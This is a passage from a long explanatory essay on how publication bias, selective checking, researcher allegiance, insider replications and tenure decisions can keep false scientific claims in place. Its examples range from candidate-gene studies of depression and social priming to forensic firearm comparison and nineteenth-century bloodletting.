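In the model, researchers test one claim again and again. Each test comes out positive or negative, with fixed error rates. Journals publish all the positive results but only some of the negative ones. Readers see only the published results, and after each one they revise their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. Their only mistake is that they don't allow for the missing results. Testing stops when belief is high enough for the claim to count as a fact, or low enough for everyone to drop it.

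If a test has 80 percent power and a 5 percent false positive rate, a positive result is 16 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false (0.80 against 0.05), so readers multiply the odds that the claim is true by 16. A negative result is 4.75 times as likely when the claim is false (0.95 against 0.20), so they divide the odds by 4.75. Readers who start at even odds and require 99.9 percent certainty will accept the claim after three positive results in a row.

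Suppose the claim is false and researchers test it 1,000 times. They get about 50 positive results and 950 negative ones. If journals publish one negative result in 20, readers see 50 positive papers and about 48 negative ones. A positive paper raises belief in the claim much more than a negative one lowers it, so belief in the false claim rises, on average, as researchers do more studies.

With these error rates, belief in a false claim tends to grow in the model only if negative results are less than about 9 percent as likely to be published as positive ones. When tests are weaker, a larger share of negative results must be published to prevent this. Nissen and colleagues found that with 60 percent power and a strict standard of proof, a false claim was likely to be accepted as fact unless negative results were at least 20 percent as likely to be published as positive ones.

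The real publication rate for negative results is hard to estimate because unpublished results are usually invisible. Drug trials are an exception, because companies have to register them with the US Food and Drug Administration. Nissen and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis of antidepressant trials, which found that journals published 37 of 38 positive trials as positive but only 3 of 24 negative trials as negative. A negative result was therefore about 13 percent as likely as a positive one to be published as such, which is close to the tipping point. Journals published another five negative trials as if they were positive, a possibility the model's basic version leaves out. If researchers recast negative tests of a false claim at that rate, about two-thirds of the published tests would be positive. Antidepressants may still work, since the analysis shows only how the trial results were published.

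Some of the model's other results are less obvious:

- True claims almost always become facts, so the danger is nearly all on one side.
- Demanding more evidence doesn't reliably help. With a 25 percent false positive rate and fewer than about 30 percent of negative results in print, a stricter standard makes it more likely that a false claim will be accepted, because readers wait for more papers and the papers lean the wrong way.
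- What readers believed at the start makes little difference, unless the tests are poor and the standard of proof is low.
- If negative results become easier to publish as a claim becomes better established, far fewer false claims survive.

Some evidence suggests that the last of these happens. In evolutionary biology, early papers on the idea that symmetrical animals are more attractive to mates all reported strong associations, and negative results appeared more often once the idea was well known. By then, journal editors may have found negative results surprising enough to print.

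Real readers are less naive than the model's readers, and many discount a literature that reports only positive results. Nissen and colleagues note that researchers also abandon claims without settling them, and that an accepted falsehood may eventually clash with other facts. But the model may be too optimistic in assuming that people read everything that is published. The contrary papers on beta amyloid were all published, but other researchers rarely cited them, so someone who finds papers through citations would be not much more likely to see them than if they had stayed unpublished.

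### Measurements that follow earlier ones

Researchers can also filter results before anyone writes a paper, by checking unwelcome ones more carefully. Richard Feynman described this in "Cargo Cult Science", a 1974 address to graduating students at Caltech. Robert Millikan had measured the charge of the electron by watching charged oil drops move through air, and his answer was slightly low because he used a wrong figure for the air's viscosity. Feynman said that each later measurement was a little higher than the last. Physicists who got a number well above Millikan's looked for a mistake and found a reason to discard it, while those whose number was close to his looked less hard.

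Millikan was wrong by more than he thought. His 1917 value was 4.774 (in units of 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units), with a stated uncertainty of 0.005. The modern value is 4.803, a difference of nearly six times that uncertainty. But published values probably rose less smoothly than Feynman made it sound. Raymond Birge, a physicist who compiled recommended values of the constants, gave 4.770 in 1929 and 4.8025 in 1941. In between, physicists had obtained a higher charge from X-ray measurements of crystals, which don't depend on air, and had traced the discrepancy to the figure Millikan had used for the viscosity of air. Anyone who repeated the oil-drop experiment with that figure would have got nearly the old answer, however evenly they checked their results. So a shared mistake explains part of the delay, and Feynman offered no way to tell how much.

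"Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants" (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) is a more systematic study that compared old measurements and recommended values with later, more accurate ones. It found that physicists had consistently understated how wrong they might be. For the speed of light, for example, Birge recommended 299,796 kilometres per second in 1929 and 299,776 in 1941, each time with an uncertainty of 4. The true figure is about 299,792, so the first value was within its stated error, but the second was wrong by four times that error. Several measurements in the 1930s had agreed on the lower figure, and their agreement must have looked like confirmation.

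Feynman's explanation could account for the understated errors, but so could a simpler one, that people underestimate problems they haven't thought of. Some physicists now guard against selective checking by having software add a secret number to their result and subtracting that number only after they have finished looking for mistakes. To catch a wrong input that experiments share, a specialty also needs a second method with different weaknesses. The X-ray measurements were that second method for Millikan's result.

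### Candidate genes for depression

Research on genes and depression had almost all of these problems. From the 1990s, psychiatric researchers picked "candidate" genes that seemed biologically likely to matter and compared which versions people with and without depression had. The favourite was SLC6A4, which helps clear away serotonin, the signalling chemical that many antidepressants act on. A stretch of this gene, 5-HTTLPR, comes in a short and a long form.

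Early papers reported links between the serotonin transporter gene and depression, but later ones often failed to find them. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events were more strongly associated with depression in people who carried the gene's short form. This could explain the conflicting results if the gene mattered only under stress. Other researchers had cited their paper more than 8,000 times by July 2018.

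A review of 103 papers on combinations of genes and environments, published from 2000 to 2009, found that the studies were small, with a median sample of 345 people, and that 65 percent of the papers reported positive results. Among new findings, 96 percent were significant, compared with 27 percent of attempts to repeat earlier ones. The failed attempts had larger samples than the successful ones. Publication bias would produce this pattern, because small studies with negative results are less likely to be published than large ones.

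Later studies scanned the whole genome in hundreds of thousands of people without preselecting candidates, and they showed how weak these tests had been. The strongest single variant in one scan changed the odds of depression by only about 4 percent, and a study would need about 34,100 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With 345 people, the chance is about 6 percent, barely above the 5 percent false positive rate. If one candidate in ten had an effect of that size, a positive result would raise the probability that a given candidate had it from 10 percent to about 12 percent.

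Border and colleagues (2019) then tested the candidates. They searched the literature from 1991 to 2016 and found 18 genes that at least ten papers had studied in connection with depression: SLC6A4, BDNF, COMT, HTR2A, TPH1, TPH2, DRD2, DRD3, DRD4, MAOA, APOE, MTHFR, CLOCK, SLC6A3, ACE, ABCB1, DBH and DTNBP1. For 16 of these, researchers had concentrated on one variant. The team registered its analysis plan before running the tests. It used data on 621,214 people, mostly from the UK Biobank and an international psychiatric consortium, and each analysis included between 62,138 and 443,264 of them.

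They looked for links between the 16 variants and eight measures of depression, such as lifetime diagnosis and current severity. Only one link passed their threshold, between a COMT variant and a difference of under 2 percent in current severity. Chance alone would produce about 0.4 such results across that many tests. They also ran 512 tests of whether the variants mattered more for people who had suffered trauma or deprivation, and none passed the threshold. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely connected to depression than other genes were. The only partial exception was DRD2, which stood out in the consortium's data but not in the Biobank's.

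A null result like this is convincing only if the test could have detected a real effect. In the same data, childhood trauma was strongly associated with depression, with 1.66 times the odds of a diagnosis. The team also tested the 16 strongest variants from the consortium's scan in the Biobank. Three passed, within the range of two to seven that the team had expected given how small such effects are.

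In *Large Sample Sizes Cannot Compensate for Mismeasured Environments in Gene-by-Environment Research*, Vrshek-Schallhorn, Corneau and Starr (2019) objected that the study had measured stress with a few yes-or-no questions, when specialists consider a detailed interview the proper method. They cited an estimate that questionnaires capture only 16 percent of the variation that interviews do. They also argued that a larger sample can average out random error but not systematic error, and that combining different kinds of stress could hide a real effect, because a quarrel with a partner and the loss of a job may work differently, even in opposite directions. In *Measurement Error Cannot Account for Failed Replications of Historic Candidate Gene-by-Environment Hypotheses* (2019), Border and colleagues replied that their measures of both interpersonal and other stress did predict depression.

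The point about random error isn't enough to defend the old findings. If a questionnaire captures 16 percent of the variation, 115,000 people provide about as much information as 18,000 measured perfectly, which is still more than 50 times the usual sample. In the original paper, the team had also simulated an extreme case in which coin tosses decided half the diagnoses and half the reports of trauma. Even then, they would almost certainly have detected an effect large enough for a study of 1,000 people to have an even chance of finding it.

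The objection about systematic error is stronger, and the Biobank data can't fully resolve it. But it applies only to genes that act through stress, so it doesn't explain the failure to find direct links. It also weakens much of the older evidence because, by the letter's own account, research on genes and environments had brought back the quick questionnaires. A separate analysis of 38,802 people, also planned in advance, did not support Caspi's finding either. A particular gene could still have a narrower effect under a particular kind of stress, but the hundreds of earlier papers are poor evidence for it. Someone who believes in such an effect would have to name the gene, the kind of stress and the direction of the effect, and then test it in a large sample using interviews, which would be expensive.

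### Questions to ask of any test

Before looking at the findings, a reader can try to write down what result would have counted against the claim. This is harder than it sounds. Vrshek-Schallhorn and colleagues mention a theory that the same genetic variant makes people worse off in bad surroundings and better off in good ones. The theory may be true, but until someone says in advance which surroundings count as bad, an association in either direction will seem to fit it. Statistical power matters too, because a study of 345 people that finds nothing is hardly evidence against a small effect.

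A reader can check whether the researchers decided in advance what result would count as a failure. Many trials, and a growing number of other studies, have a dated plan in a public register, and the reader can compare its main outcome and sample size with those in the paper. Changes aren't always suspicious, and Border and colleagues published a list of theirs. If the researchers planned only to "explore" a relationship, they didn't specify what result would count as a failure.

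Registers also help show whether a negative result would have been published, because they list studies that never led to a paper. Registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist, mostly remove the doubt. Otherwise, the share of positive results in the specialty is a useful clue. Nissen and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 90 percent of papers in psychology and ecology reported positive findings in 2007. Even if every hypothesis in a field were true, tests with 80 percent power would come out positive only 80 percent of the time. If a specialty reports a higher share than that, either its tests are unusually powerful and its hypotheses unusually often true, or some of its results are missing.

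## Comparing insiders' results with independent ones

Even when a test is large and has a registered plan, the people running it may have reasons to want a particular result. A reader can check how much this matters in a specialty by comparing the results of tests run by people with a stake in a claim with the results of tests run by everyone else.

The reader should choose a rule for sorting studies into insider and independent before looking at the results. Shared authorship is the easiest rule to apply, but it counts an original author's former student as independent. Rules based on training or income identify more insiders but require more judgment. The two groups of studies should also test the same claims with similar methods and sample sizes, because otherwise a difference in results may have nothing to do with who ran the tests. Most published comparisons fall short of this, but the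 beta amyloid papers that Greenberg traced come close because one laboratory had produced all the supportive data.

### Who repeats a study

In *Replications in Psychology Research*, Makel, Plucker and Hegarty (2012) searched everything published since 1900 in the 100 psychology journals with the highest impact factors. About 1.6 percent of the articles used the term "replication". The researchers read 500 of those, chosen at random, and found that 68 percent were actual replications, which implies that about 1 percent of all articles were. About half of the replications came from the scientists who had done the original experiment, Yong (2012) reports in *Psychologists do some soul-searching*. Replications succeeded 92 percent of the time when an original author took part and 65 percent when none did. The share done by original teams was similar in education research, at 48.2 percent of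 the 221 replications in that field's top journals, according to Inside Higher Ed.

The gap between 92 and 65 percent has several possible causes. Many of the same-author replications appeared in the same paper as the original experiment, and a paper whose second experiment contradicts its first is hard to publish, so failures are probably missing. Outsiders may choose to repeat findings they already doubt. The search also missed most replications. *Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging* describes a check of 1,224 articles, nearly 20 percent of which reported a replication. Searching databases for the word would have missed more than 80 percent of those articles, and nobody knows whether the missed replications would show the same gap.

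*Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) makes a tighter comparison, using 70 replications that closely followed the original methods. Social priming is the idea that slight cues change how people behave, for example that thinking about professors helps people do better on a trivia quiz right afterward. Of the 18 replications that included an original author, 12 found a significant effect in the original direction. None of the 52 independent replications did. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations in the replications with an original author and 0.002 in the independent ones.

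Zero successes out of 52 is a plausible result if none of these effects exist. About one test in 40 would still come out significant in the expected direction by chance, so the expected number of successes in 52 tests is 1.3, and the chance of seeing none is 27 percent.

Original authors also tended to use weaker methods. The median sample was 60 participants in successful replications and 132 in failed ones, and only one of the 27 preregistered replications succeeded. But weak methods can't be the whole explanation, because the team's counts imply that at least 26 of the independent replications weren't preregistered either, and all of those failed.

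### Therapists who believe in the therapy

Allegiance is a researcher's prior commitment to the theory, treatment or tool under test. It is especially worrying in psychotherapy trials because therapists always know which treatment they are giving. Raters usually judge allegiance from the published report, for example by checking whether an author invented the therapy or trained the therapists.

*Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of many others. The average correlation between researchers' allegiance to a therapy and its outcome was 0.26, so allegiance was associated with about 7 percent of the variation in results. The correlation also depended on whether the people doing the meta-analysis believed that allegiance biases research, so their own views apparently affected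 their findings too.

A correlation like this could arise without bias if researchers come to prefer the therapies that work best. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012) tested that explanation in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, using 29 comparisons between versions of trauma-focused therapy, which they took to be equally effective. If allegiance only reflected real differences between treatments, it should not have predicted outcomes in these comparisons, but it explained 12 percent of the variation in them.

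That result counts against the idea that researchers back the better therapy, but it doesn't show how allegiance affects results. Committed researchers might report selectively, deliver the rival therapy in a weak form, or be unusually good at delivering their own. Munder, Gerger and colleagues (2011) found some support for the second explanation. The link between allegiance and results was stronger in trials with weaker methods, and differences in how well the researchers had designed the treatments partly explained the link.

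*A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) covered 240 trials in 30 meta-analyses, mostly comparing therapy with a waiting list or usual care. The odds ratio in favour of therapy was 1.31 times as large in trials by researchers committed to the therapy as in other trials, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.66. In 12 of the 30 meta-analyses the difference went the other way. Among trials in which nobody checked whether therapists had delivered the treatment as planned, the odds ratio was 1.54 times as large when the researchers were committed to the therapy. Among trials with such a check, it was 0.99 times as large.

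Supporters of the skill explanation can cite those last two numbers, because if committed researchers get better results by delivering the therapy properly, the gap should vanish once everyone has to. But researchers who check delivery may also be more careful about everything else, and the interval around 0.99 runs from 0.62 to 1.56, so the gap may not have vanished. To get around this problem, *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* recommends having supporters of each therapy plan and supervise their own side of the trial.

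### Tools for predicting violence

Courts and hospitals use scoring tools to judge whether a prisoner or patient is likely to become violent. The designers of these tools may earn money from manuals, training and expert testimony. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) compared designers' tests of nine common tools with independent tests. It covered 104 samples from 83 studies, with 30,165 people in total. Twelve of the samples came from studies that designers had co-written.

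For each sample, the team divided the odds that the tool had flagged a person who later offended by the odds that it had flagged a person who did not. A useless tool scores 1. The average score was 6.22 in the designers' studies and 3.08 in the independent ones. If a tool flags half of the people who do not offend, it would flag 86 percent of those who do with a score of 6.22, and about 75 percent with a score of 3.08.

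The two piles differed in other ways, however. In 37 of the 92 independent samples, the tool was one that no designer's study had covered, and 21 of those 37 involved a checklist meant to measure personality. Designers tested how well their tools predicted violent offending alone in 9 of their 12 samples, while independent researchers did so in 39 of 92. Designers also made more use of tools that leave the final rating to a clinician, and these did better in independent studies too:

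| Type of tool | Designers' studies | Independent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scoring formula | 5.38 | 2.56 |
| Clinician makes the final rating | 8.60 | 5.07 |

The gap remained within each type, although neither difference was statistically significant. The gap was also no longer clear when the team counted people at moderate risk as unflagged. So the evidence that designers get better results is suggestive, and the doubling is probably too rough to rely on.

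Earlier reviewers had disagreed on this question. Blair and colleagues (2008) found that designers got better results than independent researchers with three of the tools. Harris, Rice and Quinsey (2010), who had helped to design two of those three, re-analysed the studies of their own tools and reported no real difference. They had a stake in the answer, but they also included unpublished studies and removed overlapping samples, which the first review had not done.

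The finding on disclosure is firmer. In 25 of the studies, a designer or translator of a tool was testing that tool, and none of the published papers declared this as a conflict of interest. At least six of the 16 journals asked authors for such declarations. To tell insiders' studies from independent ones, a reader therefore has to compare the authors' names with those on the manuals.

### Matching bullets to guns

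For a long time, almost no tests of forensic firearm comparison were independent. Firearm examiners use a microscope to compare the fine marks a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases, and judge whether two items came from the same gun. Their professional association's standard for a match is "sufficient agreement" between the marks, and each examiner decides from training and experience what is sufficient. Examiners designed most of the early tests of the method, took them as volunteers, and often published the results in the association's journal.

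In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed these tests in "Forensic Science in Criminal Courts". In many of them, examiners compared a batch of bullets with samples from known guns, and every bullet had come from one of those guns. This is easier than real casework, because an examiner who has matched most of the bullets can work out the rest by elimination. The false match rate in tests with this design was about 1 in 5,000.

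The advisers found only one suitably designed study. Researchers at the US Department of Energy's Ames Laboratory had given 218 examiners separate comparisons in which the right answer could be that no gun matched. In about 2,180 comparisons between different guns, the examiners declared 22 false matches and 735 inconclusive results. Five examiners made 20 of the 22 errors. Leaving out the inconclusive results, the advisers calculated a false match rate of 1 in 66, which they said could be as high as 1 in 46. They decided that one study was not enough to establish the method's validity and asked for more studies, run or overseen by people with no stake in the outcome.

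The main dispute ever since has been how to score an inconclusive answer. In an invented example, examiners compare 1,000 pairs of bullets fired from different guns. They wrongly match 20 pairs, call 500 inconclusive and correctly exclude 480.

| How to score inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| As acceptable answers | 20 / 1,000 | 2% |
| Leave them out | 20 / 500 | 4% |
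| As errors | 520 / 1,000 | 52% |

All three rates come from the same answers, so a witness who quotes "the error rate" without naming the rule tells the jury very little. Under the first rule, examiners can also lower their error rate by declining to answer when a pair looks hard.

Later studies have the same ambiguity. In a study of 173 examiners published in 2023, the FBI Laboratory and Ames reported false match rates of 0.66 percent for bullets and 0.93 percent for cartridge cases. The researchers counted inconclusive answers as acceptable, and examiners gave such answers for roughly two-thirds of the bullets and half of the cartridge cases from different guns. Leaving them out would raise both rates to about 2 percent.

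In the same year, "Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons," by the university psychologists Guyll and colleagues, reported a test of 228 examiners. When examiners gave a definite answer, they were right more than 99 percent of the time. But they correctly excluded only 63.5 percent of the pairs from different guns, because they called so many inconclusive. So outsiders have confirmed the examiners' main claim, that they seldom declare a false match in tests, and have also shown how often examiners give no definite answer.

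In "Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions" (2021), the statisticians Hofmann, Vanderplas and Carriquiry pointed out that examiners call pairs from different guns inconclusive much more often than pairs from the same gun. The rates in the first Ames study were 34 percent and 1 percent. An inconclusive answer in that study was therefore strong evidence that the guns were different, but a jury would probably take the word as neutral. In "Methodological problems in every black-box study of forensic firearm comparisons" (2024), Cuellar and colleagues added that the examiners were volunteers, that many answers were missing, and that people who know they are being tested may behave differently from usual.

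Examiners reply that "inconclusive" is the correct answer when the marks are poor, and that forcing a guess would produce more errors. They also note that some laboratories forbid them to exclude a gun on the fine marks alone, which would explain part of the imbalance. Both points are reasonable, and they make the 52 percent figure a bad estimate of how often examiners mislead a court. But neither point shows how well examiners would do on the pairs they called inconclusive. Examiners may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. The Houston Forensic Science Center has addressed this by slipping mock cases into its examiners' ordinary work, although that covers only one laboratory.

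Some courts have started to act on the criticism. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), the Supreme Court of Maryland ruled 4–3 that a firearms examiner should not have told a jury without qualification that bullets came from the defendant's gun, but could say that the marks on them were consistent with that gun. Many other American courts still admit unqualified’s testimony of this kind, though they often limit how certain the witness may sound.

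### Do insiders succeed because they are skilled?

In most of these cases, insiders could say that they get better results because they know how to do the work. The best evidence for this argument comes from the sociologist Harry Collins. In "The TEA Set" (1974), he followed laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded using published articles alone, and every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Collins called what those people passed on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that its holders can't fully write down.

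Sometimes the independent results are the wrong ones to trust. Physicists in Moscow reported that vibrations in their sapphire crystals died away remarkably slowly, and for about 20 years no Western laboratory could match the result. A team from Glasgow did so after working with the Russians. Until then, anyone who compared the Russian measurements with the independent ones would have wrongly concluded that the Russians had fooled themselves.

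Collins also saw that a dispute over failed replications can become circular, a problem he called the experimenters' regress. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves, and other groups built detectors and found none. To know whose detector worked, physicists needed to know whether there were waves to detect, but they could learn that only from a working detector. The laser builders didn't have this problem, because anyone could tell that a laser worked by seeing it burn through things.

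The philosopher Allan Franklin answered that physicists had a way out of the circle. They fed artificial pulses of known strength into the detectors, and the critics' method of analysis picked these up better than Weber's did. Weber could still say that real waves had a different shape, but he then had to explain why his method would detect that shape better. Specialists who appeal to skill can similarly name a sign of competence that doesn't depend on the disputed result.

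Psychologists have tested the skill argument directly. The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies for *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* and found that the strength of the original evidence predicted successful replication better than the characteristics of the teams did. Some original authors had objected to the replicators' methods before the work began. Many Labs 5, which Ebersole and colleagues reported in 2020, revisited ten of these disputed replications, nine of which had failed. Experts, often including original authors, reviewed and revised the protocols, and several laboratories then ran both the old and revised versions. The median correlation was 0.37 in the original studies, 0.04 with the old protocols and 0.05 with the revised ones.

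The research on ego depletion was a harder test because supporters of the idea helped design it. Ego depletion is the theory that self-control runs down with use, so people who have just resisted one temptation do worse at the next task. A 2010 analysis of 198 experiments estimated the effect at 0.62 standard deviations. In 2016, a trial in 23 laboratories found almost no effect. Roy Baumeister, who had proposed the theory, and his colleague Kathleen Vohs objected that the task was poor.

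Vohs then led a new trial, published in 2021, in which 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people using one of two procedures chosen with advice from experts on the theory. The planned analysis found an effect of 0.06, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When the team included the participants whom the plan had excluded, the effect was 0.08, which was statistically significant but about an eighth of the 2010 figure. A small effect may exist, but the large one that made the theory famous very probably does not. Vohs and her colleagues deserve credit for publishing a result that went against them.

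Another test looks at effects that researchers have already repeated with a different method in the original paper. If independent replications fail because outsiders get subtle conditions wrong, these effects should replicate independently more often than effects without such a repeat. Kunert (2016), in *Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success*, found that they were no more likely to do so. That is easier to explain if researchers were publishing only the repeats that worked.

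Mac Giolla and colleagues argue that if social priming effects are real, the skill needed to produce them must be very rare, because more than 160 researchers took part in the independent replications.

A determined defender can still argue that the people running the sessions lacked the necessary skill. The skills Collins describes can't be written down, so a better protocol wouldn't transmit them, and many of the people running sessions in both large projects were new to the experiment. The obvious remaining test is for the original researchers to run the sessions themselves under a registered plan, while someone else assigns the participants and analyses the data. If the effect appeared only when they ran the sessions, it might be real, but they would have to find out what they were doing to produce it before anyone else could use it.

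### Fruit fly immunity

Insiders can also be good critics of their own specialty. Bruno Lemaitre, an immunologist at the Swiss university EPFL, spent six years with his team and other groups checking 400 old papers on how fruit flies fight infection, according to EPFL's *Scientists investigate 400 biological cold cases*. He had co-written 44 of the papers himself. In *A retrospective analysis of 400 publications reveals patterns of irreproducibility*, Lemaitre, Popelka and colleagues (2026) took 1,006 major claims from these papers, which were published between 1959 and 2011, and searched later work for evidence on each.

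The team judged that 61 percent of the claims had held up, and other laboratories had confirmed more than nine in ten of those. Another 9 percent were partly confirmed or had mixed evidence. Published papers had contradicted only 31 claims, about 3 percent, and the team found no later test of 285 claims. This record is much better than social priming's, and the team credits the powerful genetic methods available for fruit flies and a habit of sharing materials.

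The team and its collaborators then tested 45 of those 285 claims in the laboratory, usually with a different method from the original, and 38 failed. That failure rate may not hold for the rest, because they had picked 31 of the 45 for looking suspicious, and all 31 failed. They had picked the other 14 for being easy to test, and half of those failed.

The 14 are a better guide to the claims still untested, although they weren't a random sample either. If half of the remaining 240 were also wrong, the share of failed claims would rise from 7 percent to about 19 percent. With only 14 tests, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters. The perfect record on suspicious claims suggests that experts know where the weak results are, even when nobody has published criticism of them. But the new testers presumably knew which claims were under suspicion, and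 the reports don't describe any blinding.

Peer reviewers of the revised version, *A retrospective analysis of 400 publications reveals patterns of irreplicability*, cautioned that most of the confirmations came from published papers, and that the field may have published confirmations more readily than contradictions. One reviewer thought the project was best read as an expert assessment of the literature. The team accepted that confirmation bias was possible and said so in the paper. It also pointed out that the assessments had been open to comment on a public website, and that the community's responses had changed the status of only three of more than 1,000 claims. That is mildly reassuring, though people who share a specialty's assumptions are the most likely to read such a website.

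The project also found an advantage for insiders among group leaders who started their laboratories after 1995. Those who had already published in the field as trainees in another laboratory had 3.5 percent of their claims contradicted, compared with 8.2 percent for the rest. The difference became uncertain once the team allowed for other factors, such as the university and the journal. If the difference is real, these leaders may have learned to avoid mistakes that newcomers make. They may also have learned which results the specialty expects, and claims that fit those expectations are less likely to be challenged.

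## How hiring and promotion keep a false idea in place

The established members of a specialty decide which newcomers get permanent jobs, so newcomers have a practical reason to learn which results those members expect. The economists Akerlof and Michaillat modeled that decision mathematically to see whether it could keep a false theory in place when evaluators mostly reward good research and are only somewhat biased.

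The idea came from experiments in Chicago in the 1950s and 1960s, in which researchers put two species of flour beetle into jars of flour and expected the fitter species to win every time. One species always died out, but not always the same one. The beetles ate the other species' eggs more readily than their own, so whichever species got ahead tended to pull further ahead. *Beetles* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2017), an earlier version of the work, compares a beetle that comes across an egg to a professor who decides whether a younger colleague gets tenure, a permanent post.

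### The model

Two theories compete in a field. The Better theory describes the world more accurately than the Worse one, but nobody knows which is which. The model then runs as follows:

1. Tenured scientists train students, who adopt their teacher's theory and keep it for life.
2. Each student does some research and comes up for tenure. The Better theory leads to better research on average, but luck and skill also matter, so quality is only a rough guide to who holds which theory.
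3. One tenured scientist, drawn at random, evaluates the candidate.
4. Successful candidates train students and evaluate others until they retire. The rest leave the field.

Four quantities decide the outcome, including significance and power, two terms from statistics that here describe promotion decisions. Significance, α, is the probability that an unbiased evaluator denies tenure to someone who holds the Better theory. Power, 1−β, is the probability that an unbiased evaluator denies tenure to someone who holds the Worse theory, so β is the probability that this candidate gets tenure. Even excellent evidence does not increase power if evaluators ignore it.

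The third quantity is the bias, ε. An evaluator who holds the Better theory denies tenure to a Better candidate with probability (1−ε)α and grants it to a Worse candidate with probability (1−ε)β. For an evaluator who holds the Worse theory, these probabilities are (1+ε)α and (1+ε)β. Finally, σ is the share of tenured scientists who hold the Better theory, and so the chance of drawing one as an evaluator.

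Averaging over the two kinds of evaluator gives

Better candidate's chance of tenure = 1 − α(1 + ε − 2εσ)

Worse candidate's chance of tenure = β(1 + ε − 2εσ)

The Better theory gains ground whenever the first number is larger than the second, which means whenever (α + β)(1 + ε − 2εσ) is less than 1. This is hardest to achieve when almost nobody holds the Better theory. If the Better theory can gain even then, it can gain from any starting point, and setting σ to zero and rearranging gives the condition for guaranteed progress:

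1 − β ≥ α + ε/(1+ε)

If power falls short of this, there is a tipping point, σ*, at which the two kinds of candidate do equally well:

σ* = ½[1 − (1−α−β)/((α+β)ε)]

If the Better theory starts above that share, it eventually takes over the field. If it starts below, it dies out.

If α is 0.4, power is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, unbiased evaluators would give tenure to 60 percent of Better candidates and 50 percent of Worse ones. Progress is guaranteed only if power is at least 0.567, so it is not guaranteed here, and σ* is about 0.22.

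| Share who hold the Better theory | Better candidate's chance of tenure | Worse candidate's chance, power 0.5 | Worse candidate's chance, power 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.528 | 0.590 | 0.472 |
| 10% | 0.536 | 0.580 | 0.464 |
| 22% | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| 50% | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.400 |

If one in ten tenured scientists holds the Better theory, its candidates do worse than their rivals, even though their research is better and both sides are equally biased. If power is raised to 0.6, the Better theory's candidates do better than their rivals, and the theory wins from any starting share, as long as at least one tenured scientist holds it.

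### Why weak evidence can stop progress

The economist Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay that a shortage of experiments slows the social sciences in weeding out bad theories but doesn't stop them. In the model, he is right if nobody is biased, because better candidates then always have a higher chance of tenure and weaker evidence only reduces their advantage.

Bias changes this because its effect depends on who is in the majority. In the example, the quality of their research gives Better candidates a 10-percentage-point advantage. When only a tenth of evaluators agree with them, bias lowers their chance of tenure by 6.4 points and raises their rivals' by 8, which more than cancels the advantage. As the Better theory's share of the field falls, bias hurts its candidates more, so the share falls further. The power needed to reverse the decline also rises, from 0.538 when a tenth of the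 field holds the theory to 0.567 when almost nobody does.

Friedman also took economists' continued acceptance of the theory that firms maximise profit as a sign that it was valid. In the model, a false theory can gain the same acceptance when power is low.

Akerlof and Michaillat call the bias that does this damage small, but it is small only when evaluators can barely tell good research from bad. With the α and power used above, any bias below about 0.11 is harmless. The Worse theory could still win in several variants of the model, including ones where committees decide or the Better scientists have more students. In the 2017 version, the two camps have different biases, and whether the Worse theory can win depends only on how biased its own supporters are, because a tiny minority rarely gets to evaluate anyone. However, a more biased minority can survive with a smaller share.

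### Bloodletting

Power can be low because nobody has a good test. Few astronomers accepted Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves until Galileo's telescope showed them the phases of Venus, more than 60 years after Copernicus published it. Power can also be low because the people who decide on promotion don't use the tests they have, as in Akerlof and Michaillat's example of bloodletting.

In the 1830s Pierre Louis, a Paris physician, compared pneumonia patients bled in the first four days of illness with patients bled on days five to nine. The death rate was 76 percent higher among those bled earlier. An American medical journal praised Louis's book as one of the most important medical works of the century, but few doctors adopted his method of counting outcomes. In the 1860s John Hughes Bennett reported that he had treated 105 pneumonia patients in Edinburgh without bleeding them and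 that none had died. More than a third of pneumonia patients there had died when bleeding was standard. The 1909 edition of William Osler's leading textbook still called local bloodletting, with cups or leeches, "certainly advantageous in robust subjects", and similar advice remained in print until at least 1942.

Louis's evidence was weaker than this makes it sound. Michaillat, in *The Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences*, calls it an early randomized controlled trial, but patients weren't assigned by chance, so those bled early may have been sicker. The groups were also small, with 18 deaths among the 41 patients bled early and 9 among the 36 bled later, and there was no group that wasn't bled. Bennett's result is much harder to dismiss, although he compared his patients with earlier ones whose illnesses may have differed. Osler's advice also concerned milder bleeding than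 Louis had studied, and by 1909 doctors were bleeding far fewer patients. Doctors did change their practice, but they did so slowly and not mainly because of the numbers.

The historian John Harley Warner read nineteenth-century doctors' letters and reports and found that doctors thought their duty was to observe the patient in front of them. They refused to give up a treatment they had seen work just because "somebody else's numbers" counted against it. A young man became a physician by showing that he could carry out existing practice, much as surgical trainees later had to perform radical mastectomies. His opinion of Louis's figures didn't affect whether he qualified, so a doctor who believed in a useless treatment was about as likely to qualify as one who didn't. In the model's terms, power was hardly higher than significance, whatever the evidence.

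An outsider therefore can't assume that a specialty has learned from a good trial just because the trial exists. An outsider would also benefit from knowing what trainees have to do to qualify, and whether they could qualify while rejecting the standard practice.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

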